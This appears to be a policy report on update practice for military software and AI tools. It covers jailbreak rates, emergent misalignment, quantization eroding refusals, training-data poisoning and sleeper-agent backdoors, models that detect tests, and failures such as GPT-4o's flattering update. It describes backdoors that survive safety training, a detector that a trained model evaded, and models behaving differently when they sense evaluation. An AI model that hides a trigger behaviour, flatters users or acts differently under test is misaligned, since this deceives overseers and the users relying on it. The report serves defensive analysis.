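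Jailbreaks, in which the users themselves get around a model's safety rules, have also become harder on some systems. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the time its testers needed to find a general jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The testers still broke every system they tested. Davies credits the gains to engineering effort, since a model's general ability had almost no relationship to its resistance to jailbreaks.

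That effort does not always carry over to the next release. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used two kinds of automated attack with 7,826 harmful requests. The attacks succeeded in 5.8 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.7 percent against the newer Fable 5 and 8.2 percent against its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a different AI model to attack Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the increase. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of security flaws in model-written code, reports a similar dip in security. In three Chinese model families, the gap between code that works and code that is also secure widened in the middle versions, which a comparison of only the oldest and newest versions would have missed.

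A control gate can replay a library of known attacks against each version, which would probably have caught a change as large as the one in Opus 4.8. But these libraries go out of date. Anthropic stopped using one benchmark because its models had scored near the maximum for several releases, so the scores no longer distinguished them. Real attackers also adapt to the model they are attacking. The gate therefore needs new attacks regularly, as well as people who try to break the particular tool with its own documents and permissions in place.

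### Further training

Programs can train a vendor's model further on their own data, a step called fine-tuning. The logistics command might train its assistant on old maintenance records so that it handles local abbreviations. Fine-tuning is a model update even if the vendor has released nothing new.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. They called this effect emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reproduced it by training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 model on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 percent, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 percent to 46.2 percent.

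The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity as it ran to make it more honest. This cut the share of misaligned answers to between 21 and 24 percent and raised the honesty score above its original level. The repair is useful, but a model that gives misaligned answers this often is still unfit for use.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage is broad but affects some test questions much more than others. A short safety test could therefore miss the damage if it happened to contain only questions that the model still answers well. Zhang and colleagues could partly predict the results for individual questions from the model's internal activity before the training. If that method proves reliable, it might help testers choose which questions to ask.

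After such training, the spare-parts assistant could answer every question about part numbers correctly, because its performance on that task might really have improved. A control gate would catch the problem only if it also reran tests on unrelated subjects. Ordinary maintenance records are much less dangerous than deliberately bad advice, so effects as large as those in the experiments seem unlikely. But *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* cites evidence that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, in some areas more than in others. Old records may also contain habits the command doesn't want to teach, such as skipping an approval to save time.

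### Compressed models for ships and small devices

Quantization rounds a model's parameters so that each takes fewer bits to store. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version can run on a laptop or a ship's own server, which may have no connection to a large data center. Rounding slightly changes almost every parameter, and developers often check afterward only whether the model still produces good text.

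Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that check is enough, using 51 combinations of six models and various compression levels. In nine combinations, text quality improved or fell by no more than 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 12 percentage points. A tenth combination narrowly missed these thresholds. In the worst case, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model gained 8 points on a measure of text quality and lost 68 points on refusals.

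The compression method made a large difference. Two popular 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, produced seven of the nine cases, while the three mildest formats changed refusal rates by less than 3 points. Kadadekar also built a quick screening test based on how the wording of refusals changes. It flagged all ten dangerous combinations and cleared about two-thirds of the other compressed versions, but it was tuned on the same data, so it may work less well on other models.

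Other research suggests that the effect of compression is hard to predict. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can make a model refuse more often as well as less. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that large models behave more consistently after compression than small ones. Kadadekar's largest models had about 7 billion parameters, so the results may overstate the danger for much larger models. But a tool for a soldier's handheld device would probably use a model of the size Kadadekar tested.

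Test results for the full model are therefore poor evidence of what the compressed model will refuse. Compression changes the file's digital fingerprint, which a pipeline can easily detect, so the gate could require the safety tests to be repeated on that exact file. If the factory compresses the model after testing it but before signing the release, a valid signature will cover a model that nobody has tested.

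Attackers can also exploit compression. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers prepared a model that behaved normally at full size but maliciously after compression.

### Poisoned training data and backdoors

Attackers can also tamper with a model before the customer receives it by planting examples in its training data, which is called poisoning. Poisoning can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in its input. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

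Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger, at every model size tested. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of their training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

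Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, and today's leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show whether 250 documents could plant a subtler behavior in one of them. But the team also poisoned the further training of Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5, and a trigger then made them comply with harmful requests they otherwise refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data.

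A list of datasets can therefore name every source correctly and still not show a military buyer that 250 documents among many millions are poisoned. An attacker also gets a new opportunity each time a vendor trains a new version on fresh web data. In one of the team's experiments, additional clean training slowly weakened a backdoor, so a later version might lose it by accident. How fast it faded, however, depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

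Safety training does not reliably remove harmful behavior from a model. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents," models that behaved helpfully in tests but harmfully when they encountered a trigger, such as a particular year in their instructions. The harmful behavior survived standard safety training. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that such models can pass ordinary safety evaluations because those tests don't include the trigger.

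Detection has improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner did less well when the backdoor made models write insecure code in varying ways. Because the tests included only 13 clean models, the scanner's true false-alarm rate could still be about 20 percent.

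The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) needs only the file of weights and does not require running the model. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models, but it failed against an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to evade it. A different technique, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), never set off the backdoor but produced phrases similar to the trigger, which would at least give an investigator something to follow up. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes specialized training that removed some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. The 2024 result therefore holds for standard safety training but not for every possible treatment.

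A control gate could run these scanners on any model whose weights the department holds. If a program reaches a commercial model only through the vendor's service, the vendor would have to run them. A detection is a good reason to stop a release, but a clean result is much weaker evidence for approving one. This is because researchers planted most of the backdoors in these experiments, and an intelligence service would presumably test its own backdoors against the published scanners before using them.

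### Models that recognize a test

Models do not always behave the same way in a test as they do at work, though all these tests assume they do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. When leading models are shown a record of a conversation and asked whether it comes from a test or from real use, they answer correctly well above chance. In other experiments, strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being in a test changed its behavior, but the size and even the direction of the change differed between models.

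Models' ability to detect tests complicates comparisons between versions. If a new version detects tests more often than the old one and behaves better when it does, it can get a better safety score without being any safer in deployment. Some models' written reasoning includes remarks that they may be in a test, which alerts testers, but test awareness can also influence behavior without appearing in the text.

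Anthropic found signs of test awareness in Opus 4.8 and judged that they had only modest effects on its behavior. Opus 5 said it suspected a test less often than three of the company's other recent models did, and Anthropic could not explain why. When the company examined the model's internal activity, it still found cases in which Opus 5 was aware of a grader without mentioning it, which a tester who read only the model's text would have missed.

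Whether a model detects that it is being tested probably matters less for factual questions, since a model that can give the right part number is unlikely to give a wrong one just because it is outside a test. The risk is greater for refusals, honesty and rule-breaking, where the model could behave either way. A military program has an advantage over public benchmarks because it holds thousands of real questions from its users. If it replays them in their original format, with the usual documents and tools attached, the new version will have fewer clues that it is in a test. The staging environment can still reveal the test, for instance if every order number starts with "TEST."

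## What past updates of commercial software and AI services show

Tests before a release can only predict what it will do. Commercial companies have updated software on millions of machines for decades, and some publish detailed accounts when an update fails or when attackers exploit a flaw before a fix arrives. These accounts are good evidence of how things go wrong but much weaker evidence of how often, because hardly anyone publishes a report on an update that worked.

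### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Beattie and colleagues recommended waiting 10 or 30 days to install a patch, but left each administrator to guess how fast attackers would move. Google's threat researchers have since measured this. In 2018, attackers first exploited a flaw an average of 63 days after the patch was released, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024 the average was minus one day, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates minus seven days for 2025, meaning that attacks began an average of a week before a patch was available.

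Patches still matter because other attackers usually follow the first. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patches came out in late July 2025, and three more did so afterward. The average also covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few very early attacks can lower it considerably. But the number of exploited flaws is growing. Rapid7 (2026), which sells security products, counted 146 newly published serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 a year earlier.

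### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites whose programming language is known use PHP. On October 21, 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) quotes researchers at Wiz, one of the companies that investigated them, as saying the flaws had existed for decades. Proving that they could be exploited had been close to the limit of human ability until AI models made it much easier.

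@IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that a PHP developer noticed signs of one flaw in 2024 but found no way to attack it. Each proposed repair had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software, and the developers could not agree on one. On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause. The fix came 71 days later, in October, so even customers who installed it immediately had spent ten weeks running software that its developers knew could be attacked.

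PHP's developers had given the fix to Linux distributors in advance so that the distributors' users would not have to wait. Then information about the flaws leaked, and the developers released the fix a day early. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack. Chainguard, which supplies secured software packages, released repaired versions more than six hours before the agreed time, which gave attackers a chance to compare them with the old ones.

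Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on October 17, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the official release, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

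Far fewer attacks succeeded. *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, describes the worst known case, in which someone took over 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in four countries, including two belonging to an organization affiliated with the US government. An attack depends on how each server arranges its memory, so attackers have to adapt it to every target. Hacktron found that leading AI models could do this in hours, while the openly available models it tested failed. If the open models catch up, this protection will largely disappear.

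ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* quotes experts who thought, three weeks later, that the threat had been overblown. They may be right about the damage, but nobody could have known on October 21 how few attacks would succeed. Many organizations had taken their sites offline, which presumably kept the number down. The count of confirmed break-ins is probably too low, because one form of the attack could read passwords from a server's memory without running any code there, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out. An administrator who patched late therefore could not prove that nothing had leaked.

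Estimates of how fast people patched differ widely. Wiz found that the number of vulnerable machines reachable from the internet fell by about 67 percent in the first week, though nearly half of the affected organizations still had at least one. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys found about 29 million of 46 million servers still vulnerable after two weeks. Wiz and Censys observed different groups of machines. Version numbers are also an unreliable sign of whether a server is patched, because Linux distributors often add a fix to an older version without changing its number.

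Other owners did not realize that they had PHP. The firewalls, for example, use it to run their management pages. The Dutch national cybersecurity center was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws, and a week after the release it had not yet determined whether 354 of them were affected. A military program with an accurate bill of materials could check its own software for PHP in minutes, but it could not do the same for bought equipment, whose contents only the supplier may know.

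PHP rebuilt its Windows packages within days to repair a flaw in a bundled component, according to PHP's *News Archive* (2026). In November it released fixes for 17 more flaws, seven of them critical. Root.cz's *PHP opravuje sedm kritických chyb, phpAfterShell obchází říjnovou záplatu* reports that one of the seven bypassed the October repair, so everyone who had updated in October had to update again. An office that took 30 days to review the October release would have approved it at about the time the November release made it obsolete.

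PHP also published settings that blocked some routes of attack, but warned that only the update fully solved the problem. Cloudflare added filters for the known attacks. Such measures can give a program a few hours to test a patch. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organizations to consider disconnecting any system they could not fix at once. A command could disconnect the spare-parts assistant for a day, though perhaps not during a major operation.

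### Updating against state-linked attackers

PHP is a single, extreme case. *Software Updates Strategies*, by Giorgio Di Tizio, Michele Armellini and Fabio Massacci, compares update policies over 12 years of attacks by advanced persistent threats, the groups a military network has most reason to fear. Its database, built from more than 500 reports, covers 86 groups and about 350 attack campaigns between 2008 and January 2020. The attackers exploited at least one software flaw in 162 of these campaigns. Of those 162, 119 relied entirely on flaws that were already public, contrary to the reputation of such groups.

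The researchers then collected the release date of each version of five common Windows programs, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Acrobat Reader. For every month, they worked out which versions a company would have had installed under a given update policy and checked whether each campaign could have exploited them. One policy was to install every version immediately, and another was to install each one after a delay. A third, "reactive" policy was to ignore new versions until somebody published a flaw in the installed one, and then wait for the same delay before updating.

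| Policy | Updates installed over 12 years | Campaigns that could have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Every version, at once | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every version, one month late | 357 | 58–64% |
| Reactive, one month late | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every version, three months late | 350 | 72–75% |
| Reactive, three months late | 44 | 74–76% |
| Every version, seven months late | 337 | 86–88% |
| Reactive, seven months late | 44 | 85–86% |

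The figures are ranges because most reports give only the month of an attack. When an update and an attack happened in the same month, the lower figure assumes that the update came first, and the higher figure assumes that the attack did. The range for immediate updates is very wide, so much of their benefit depends on whether the update or the attack comes first within a few weeks. The study cannot show how the risk from a three-day delay compares with the risk from a three-week delay, which is what an office with a fast review would most like to know.

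For organizations that cannot update immediately, the reactive policy gave almost the same protection as installing every update late, with about 12 percent of the updates. The harm came from delay, and installing versions without a needed security fix added little protection. This supports a program that skips most feature releases and installs security fixes quickly.

The researchers treat these percentages as upper limits and put more trust in the comparison between policies. The percentages assume that all the campaigns target the company, that an attack works whenever the vulnerable version is present, and that attackers keep using a flaw until the end of the period, so they don't give a company's yearly chance of a break-in. The researchers measured the burden of updating only by the number of updates, without counting how many broke something. The data also don't reach the period when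 attacks typically began before the patch was released.

The reactive policy would be harder to apply to an AI model. It relies on a public catalogue that links each flaw to the affected versions, and no comparable catalogue covers weaknesses in models. The command that runs the spare-parts assistant could use the policy for its servers, but it would need its own tests to learn whether a new model fixed anything important.

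### The CrowdStrike crash

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices and disrupted hospitals and airlines. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, this was less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. The company's product, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. Its sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a single error can stop the whole machine.

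CrowdStrike updated Falcon in two ways. New versions of the sensor went through long internal tests and Microsoft's certification program. Between versions, the company sent out small files of detection rules so that Falcon could recognize new attacks quickly. It treated these files as configuration data, not code. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of them caused the crash:

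1. In February 2024, a new sensor version introduced a type of rule with 21 fields. The sensor's code supplied values for only 20.
2. Developers ran 12 automated test cases. All of them had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never looked for the missing value. The new type also passed a stress test, and the first rules of this type worked on customers' machines.
3. On July 19, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a particular value in field 21. An automatic validator checked the file against the written definition, which promised 21 values, and approved it.
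4. The sensor looked for the 21st value, read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

The fault had existed for five months before a data change triggered it. Microsoft's certification did not catch it because the tests used the rule files that existed at the time. Military authorization has the same weakness when officials examine the code but programs later change the data or instructions it reads.

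CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed each time they started and could not download the correction. Technicians had to delete the file from these computers by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 percent of Windows sensors were back online on July 24 and about 99 percent on July 29, more than a week after the faulty update.

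CrowdStrike had released the rules to all customers without a staged rollout. Before July 2024, even customers who deliberately ran an older sensor received new rules immediately, so a cautious update policy protected them less than it seemed to. CrowdStrike now sends each file to a small test group first and then to successively larger groups, with time between them to look for crashes and false alarms. Customers can also choose when to receive new rules.

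### Malicious code inside genuine updates

Customers can also install an update that an attacker has altered. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that administrators use to monitor their networks. Russian intelligence officers entered the company's systems in 2019 and practiced by inserting harmless code into Orion. In February 2020 they began inserting a backdoor.

CrowdStrike later analyzed the attackers' tool, which ran on the server that built Orion and waited for a build to start. It then replaced one source file with an infected copy and restored the original when the build finished, so a developer who read the source code afterward would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished program as usual, and customers began downloading infected updates in March.

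The backdoor in SolarWinds' Orion software updates stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation and checked for security tools before it contacted its operators. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The attackers targeted far fewer of them for further intrusion, and the White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. No government scanner found the backdoor. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, discovered it in December 2020 after its staff investigated a suspicious new device registered to an employee's account.

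Slow updating helped in this case, since customers who had not installed the infected versions were safe. But the case is a poor argument for updating slowly in general. A customer would have had to delay updates for about nine months, until the infection was discovered, and other attackers could have used any of the unrepaired flaws in the meantime.

On the day PHP released its October fix, somebody published a malicious version of LiteLLM, an open-source library that lets an application use models from many AI companies. The malicious code ran whenever Python started. According to the library's maintainers and Microsoft, it collected passwords, cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools. A team that set its pipeline to install the newest version of everything that day could have fixed the PHP flaw and installed the malicious code. The PHP update called for more speed because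 its developers had announced it as an urgent security fix, whereas a team has little reason to install a routine library release on its first day.

### What the DORA surveys can prove

Supporters of frequent releases often cite DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a Google research program that has surveyed software professionals since 2014. In an online questionnaire, respondents estimate how often their team releases software, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of releases fail and how long recovery takes. The researchers then group teams with similar answers. For years, their main finding was that the fastest teams were also the most stable.

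The 2024 report showed a less consistent pattern. The best group released on demand, often several times a day, and about 5 percent of its changes failed. The second-fastest group released between once a day and once a week, and 20 percent of its changes failed. The next group released between once a week and once a month, but its failure rate was lower, at 10 percent. The slowest group had the highest failure rate, at 40 percent.

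A low failure rate per release can also add up to many failures. Suppose one team releases every working day, about 250 times a year, and 5 percent of its releases fail, while another releases monthly and 10 percent fail. The daily team has 12 or 13 failures a year and the monthly team has about one. The daily team may still have less downtime, because DORA's best group recovers within an hour. If the same software ran on ships where recovery took a day, the daily team would have about 12 days of downtime a year and the monthly team about one.

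The best teams may be stable for reasons other than speed. A team with good automated tests and well-organized code can release often because its releases rarely fail. Money and experienced staff could also produce both speed and stability. The respondents chose to take part and report their own performance, so a team that does not notice its failures will rate itself well. Presumably few of them work on isolated networks or need another organization's permission to install a patch. If an official ordered a weak team to release daily, the team could have more failures because it would lack the habits that protect strong teams.

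Some independent evidence supports the claim that faster releases need not weaken security. *Software Updates Strategies* cites research finding that rapid releases of the Firefox browser did not increase the number of vulnerabilities in its code. But Firefox has skilled developers and a huge number of users who report problems, so it too resembles DORA's best teams more than an average program office.

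In the 2024 survey, teams that used more AI delivered slightly more slowly and had less stable releases. In the 2025 survey, with nearly 5,000 respondents, teams that used more AI delivered faster, but their releases were still less stable. These too are correlations, but they count against assuming that a faster pipeline will automatically be more stable.

### Failed updates of AI services

AI companies change their services for millions of people at once and have published several candid accounts of changes that went wrong. The companies wrote these accounts themselves, so outsiders cannot check every cause they give.

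OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

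The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said before the release that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery at this stage and released the update based on the test and trial results. Users complained over the weekend. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours. It later said it would treat behavior problems as a reason to stop a release, even when the measurements looked good.

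A staged release did not help here because OpenAI was measuring approval, which flattery increases. The same could happen with the spare-parts assistant. Mechanics may prefer a version that always gives a confident part number to one that admits it is unsure, and its mistakes would be noticed only when the wrong part arrived.

In July 2025, xAI's Grok began praising Hitler and posting antisemitic remarks on the social network X. xAI said that the model had not changed. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to the software around it had activated old instructions to match the tone of users' posts and not to fear offending people, so Grok echoed extremist posts. The company noticed the next morning, while users were spreading screenshots, and switched off Grok's replies at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update. xAI removed the old code but did not describe any tests that the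 update had passed.

This was the second such failure in two months. In May, according to xAI, someone bypassed the usual review and changed Grok's instructions without permission, and the chatbot then kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI promised stricter review of the instructions and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The July change came through the surrounding code, so a rule covering only deliberate edits to the instructions would not have applied to it.

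Anthropic's three infrastructure faults of August and September 2025 were harder to find. None involved a new model:

- From August 5, the system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. A routine change on August 29 to the way the system spread its workload made things worse, and in the worst hour the share reached 16 percent.
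- On August 25, engineers misconfigured some servers, and Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that prepares code for the chips. It sometimes made the model overlook the most likely word. Anthropic restored the old code for the affected models between September 4 and 12.

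Anthropic normally runs standard tests and tries changes on a small group of servers first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users noticed the decline, but their complaints seemed contradictory because the three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The fix for the first fault reached Anthropic's own services by September 16, six weeks after the fault appeared.

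Anthropic published a similar account in April 2026 about Claude Code, its programming tool. In March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, and reversed this after about a month of complaints. For 15 days, a separate fault made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short. The change had passed weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a drop of about 3 percent in coding performance, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days.

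### What staging, rollback and signing would have prevented

These remedies protect against different kinds of failure, and most of the cases would have got past at least one of them.

| Case | Release to a small group first | Rollback | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Would have exposed the crash quickly | Too late for machines already crashing | No help: the file was genuine |
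| SolarWinds | Unlikely to help: the backdoor waited and hid | Removes the backdoor but not an intruder who has moved on | No help: the company signed the infected program |
| LiteLLM | Helps only if the first machines hold no real passwords | Stolen passwords still work | Helps only if the attacker cannot sign |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI tried it, and users liked the update | Worked in about a day | No help |
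| Grok | Would probably have limited the audience | Switching off the replies stopped the harm | No help |
| Claude, 2025 | Anthropic did it and missed the faults | Worked once engineers had found the cause | No help |

Signing did little in these famous cases, partly because the many cruder attacks it prevents never become famous. To guard against an attack like the one on SolarWinds, a software factory can build the same source code on separate systems and compare the results, as SolarWinds later began to do. An attacker then has to control all the systems at once.

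Rollback worked best for the AI services because the companies ran the models on their own servers and still had the old versions. A military program would need the same control, because if the vendor replaces the model inside GenAI.mil and removes the previous one, the program cannot restore it on its own.

Staged release has the clearest benefit, although the right length of each stage depends on the fault. Computers running the bad CrowdStrike file crashed as soon as the sensor used the new rule, so an hour on a few hundred varied machines would very likely have exposed the fault. Most programs could wait an hour even for the PHP fix if they switched on the filters and disconnected the most exposed servers. An hour would not have revealed GPT-4o's flattery or Claude's rare errors. For a new model, a small group of mechanics might need to use the spare-parts assistant for several weeks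 while somebody compares its part numbers with the parts that fitted.

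## What audits, tests and disputes show about military programmes

Military programmes rarely publish accounts of failed updates like the ones CrowdStrike and OpenAI published. Outsiders learn about these failures from researchers who talk to insiders, from official auditors and testers, and occasionally from a leaked memo or a lawsuit. Most of these inquiries began because someone suspected a problem, so they are better evidence of how military updates go wrong than of how often they do.

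### Practitioners' accounts of the approval process

Carroll, a Space Force major, based *Outpaced* on official documents, congressional testimony, earlier research and the experience of authorizing officials, program managers and contractors. She had no reliable figures on timing, so she could describe where approvals get stuck but not how long each obstacle delays them or how much time each reform saves.

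Carroll shows how the obstacles combine through an invented program manager who wants to field a swarm of AI drones. The choice between pushing an update through and holding it for months comes from this story. A vague rule and an overworked office could plausibly lead to that choice, but nobody has counted how many real managers push updates through and how many wait.

Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who remembered fixes "sitting on the shelf" and believed that software was the reason some civilians had died. The quotation comes from a podcast episode featuring Bryon Kroger, so the officer is presumably the Kroger who works for Rise8 and wants easier access to continuous authorization. The memory may be accurate, but it is one person's account of an unnamed incident and doesn't independently confirm Rise8's other arguments.

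The closest thing to timing data in the study is a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects. The longest approval took 36 months, and more than half of the projects lost time waiting for login credentials or portal access. The firm's clients may not be typical.

Carroll also drew a rough timeline from practitioners' experience. In it, a company seeking its first ATO spends most of its time finding the right official, learning what that official wants and choosing controls. Once a program has an ATO and a working pipeline, these early steps are largely over, and automation and monitoring matter more. This explains how advocates can report an "ATO in a day" while newcomers wait for years. The time needed for a first approval is therefore a poor guide to how long an update takes.

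An update still needs somebody's attention, however. According to Carroll, one authorizing official may be responsible for hundreds of systems with only a handful of staff. Suppose an office has 300 systems and five reviewers, and each system changes once a month. Each reviewer would have to handle 720 changes a year, or about three every working day. The office could keep up only by examining most changes very briefly or trusting automated checks.

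The quality of reviews varies too. Carroll found that assessments range from a phone call to a physical inspection. Some assessors ask cloud programs to document hardware they don't have, or struggle to understand containers, which have been standard in software development for years. Reviewing AI models requires even more specialized knowledge, so a longer review by someone who doesn't understand the model may produce more paperwork without finding more faults.

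Continuous monitoring became a formal requirement in 2014, but Carroll concludes that programs rarely achieve it. Much of the work is manual and falls to the same few staff who handle new approvals. Security operations centers, which watch networks for attacks, sometimes ask for administrator rights in applications they don't fully understand, and program staff fear that the centers will cause an outage. Officials therefore tend to look at a system again only when its authorization to operate (ATO) expires.

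"Rarely" is a judgment from practitioners, not a count. But Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, made much the same complaint in 2025, when she called ATOs "archaic." She was promoting a replacement and had reason to criticize the old process, but she was also in charge of it, which gives her criticism more weight than a vendor's.

Slow approval can also leave classified networks with older protection than public ones. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that lengthy approvals delay more secure designs in the company's government, secret and top secret clouds. Amazon would like to sell those services sooner, but the claim is plausible, and it is a reason not to assume that delay is safer.

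Reporting rules set by Congress may produce better figures. Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 sets deadlines and calls for written reasons for delays and twice-yearly reports on approvals and denials. If the department separates updates from first approvals in those reports, researchers could measure how long a finished fix waits for approval.

### AI red teams and their risks

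A red team tries to break into a system as an enemy would, so that the system's owner can fix the weaknesses the team finds. Good red teams are scarce because their members need to understand the mission, the software and current methods of attack. Carroll proposes having AI agents do much of this work continuously.

Under her plan, a program would first meet a published list of critical controls. It would then let AI agents attack the system without warning, from development through daily operation, instead of working through the remaining controls as a checklist. Programs would set aside a fixed share of their budget for this testing or list it as a separate item in their cost estimates. Compliance staff would retrain to check the agents' findings.

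This could suit frequent updates well, because an agent could attack a new release of the spare-parts assistant within hours and show whether the changes had opened a way in. An attack can also show whether a firewall stops intruders, which a checklist confirming that the firewall exists would not show.

Carroll acknowledges that staff may trust the agents too readily or stop thinking for themselves, that the agents will make mistakes, and that they would need guardrails to keep them from turning against the systems they test. A related proposal, for agents that collect security assessments from across the government, would put a great deal of information about weaknesses in one place, where it would be very useful to a spy. Carroll wants to try those agents on low-impact, unclassified systems first and never use them for nuclear command and control.

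She rates the red-team proposal as hard to carry out and gives no trial results. Agents that attack a live system could also cause outages, the same risk that makes program staff wary of security operations centers. Like the pipeline's scanners, a red team would probably not notice if a new model confused two part numbers.

Updates to the red team's own model would also make results harder to compare between releases. If the agents find fewer weaknesses after a software release, the software may have improved, or the agents' new model may be worse at attacking or more likely to refuse. To tell which, a programme would have to run the same version of the red team against both releases.

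Carroll also cites a 2021 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO found that the contracts for three of five weapon programs had no specific cybersecurity requirements when they were awarded. Contractors said that phrases such as "comply with the RMF" were too vague for them to know what the government wanted. A program that wants red-team tests of every release should therefore include that requirement in the original contract, because adding it later means paying for a contract change.

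### The F-35's six-month releases

The F-35 fighter has a much longer public record of frequent software releases. Software runs its sensors, weapons and displays. In 2018 the program began a modernization called Block 4, with new software planned about every six months. The program expected small, regular releases to bring improvements to pilots sooner than one large upgrade would.

GAO followed the effort through documents, program data and interviews, while the Pentagon's test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), did so through trials in which military crews use a weapon under realistic conditions. DOT&E does not answer to the program manager, so it has less reason than the program or its contractor to present a late release as a success.

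In its annual report for fiscal 2019, the test office concluded that the program was not keeping to its schedule. Changes meant to add a capability or fix a fault often made the software less stable or broke functions that had worked. The aircraft had 873 open deficiencies, 13 of them in the most serious category. A year later it had 871, so the program was finding deficiencies about as fast as it closed them.

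The test office was harsher in its next reports, writing that the six-month process was not working and that operational units were receiving immature, insufficiently tested software. Test teams found faults in areas including weapons, navigation, communications and cybersecurity, and developers needed extra time to fix them. Each fix took people and test flights away from the next release, making that release more likely to be late as well.

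GAO found in 2021 that the contractor, Lockheed Martin, was delivering software late and that the program office lacked good, timely data on the software's quality. GAO recommended automated data collection and targets for the most important quality measures. Without such data, the office was less likely to learn early that a release would be faulty.

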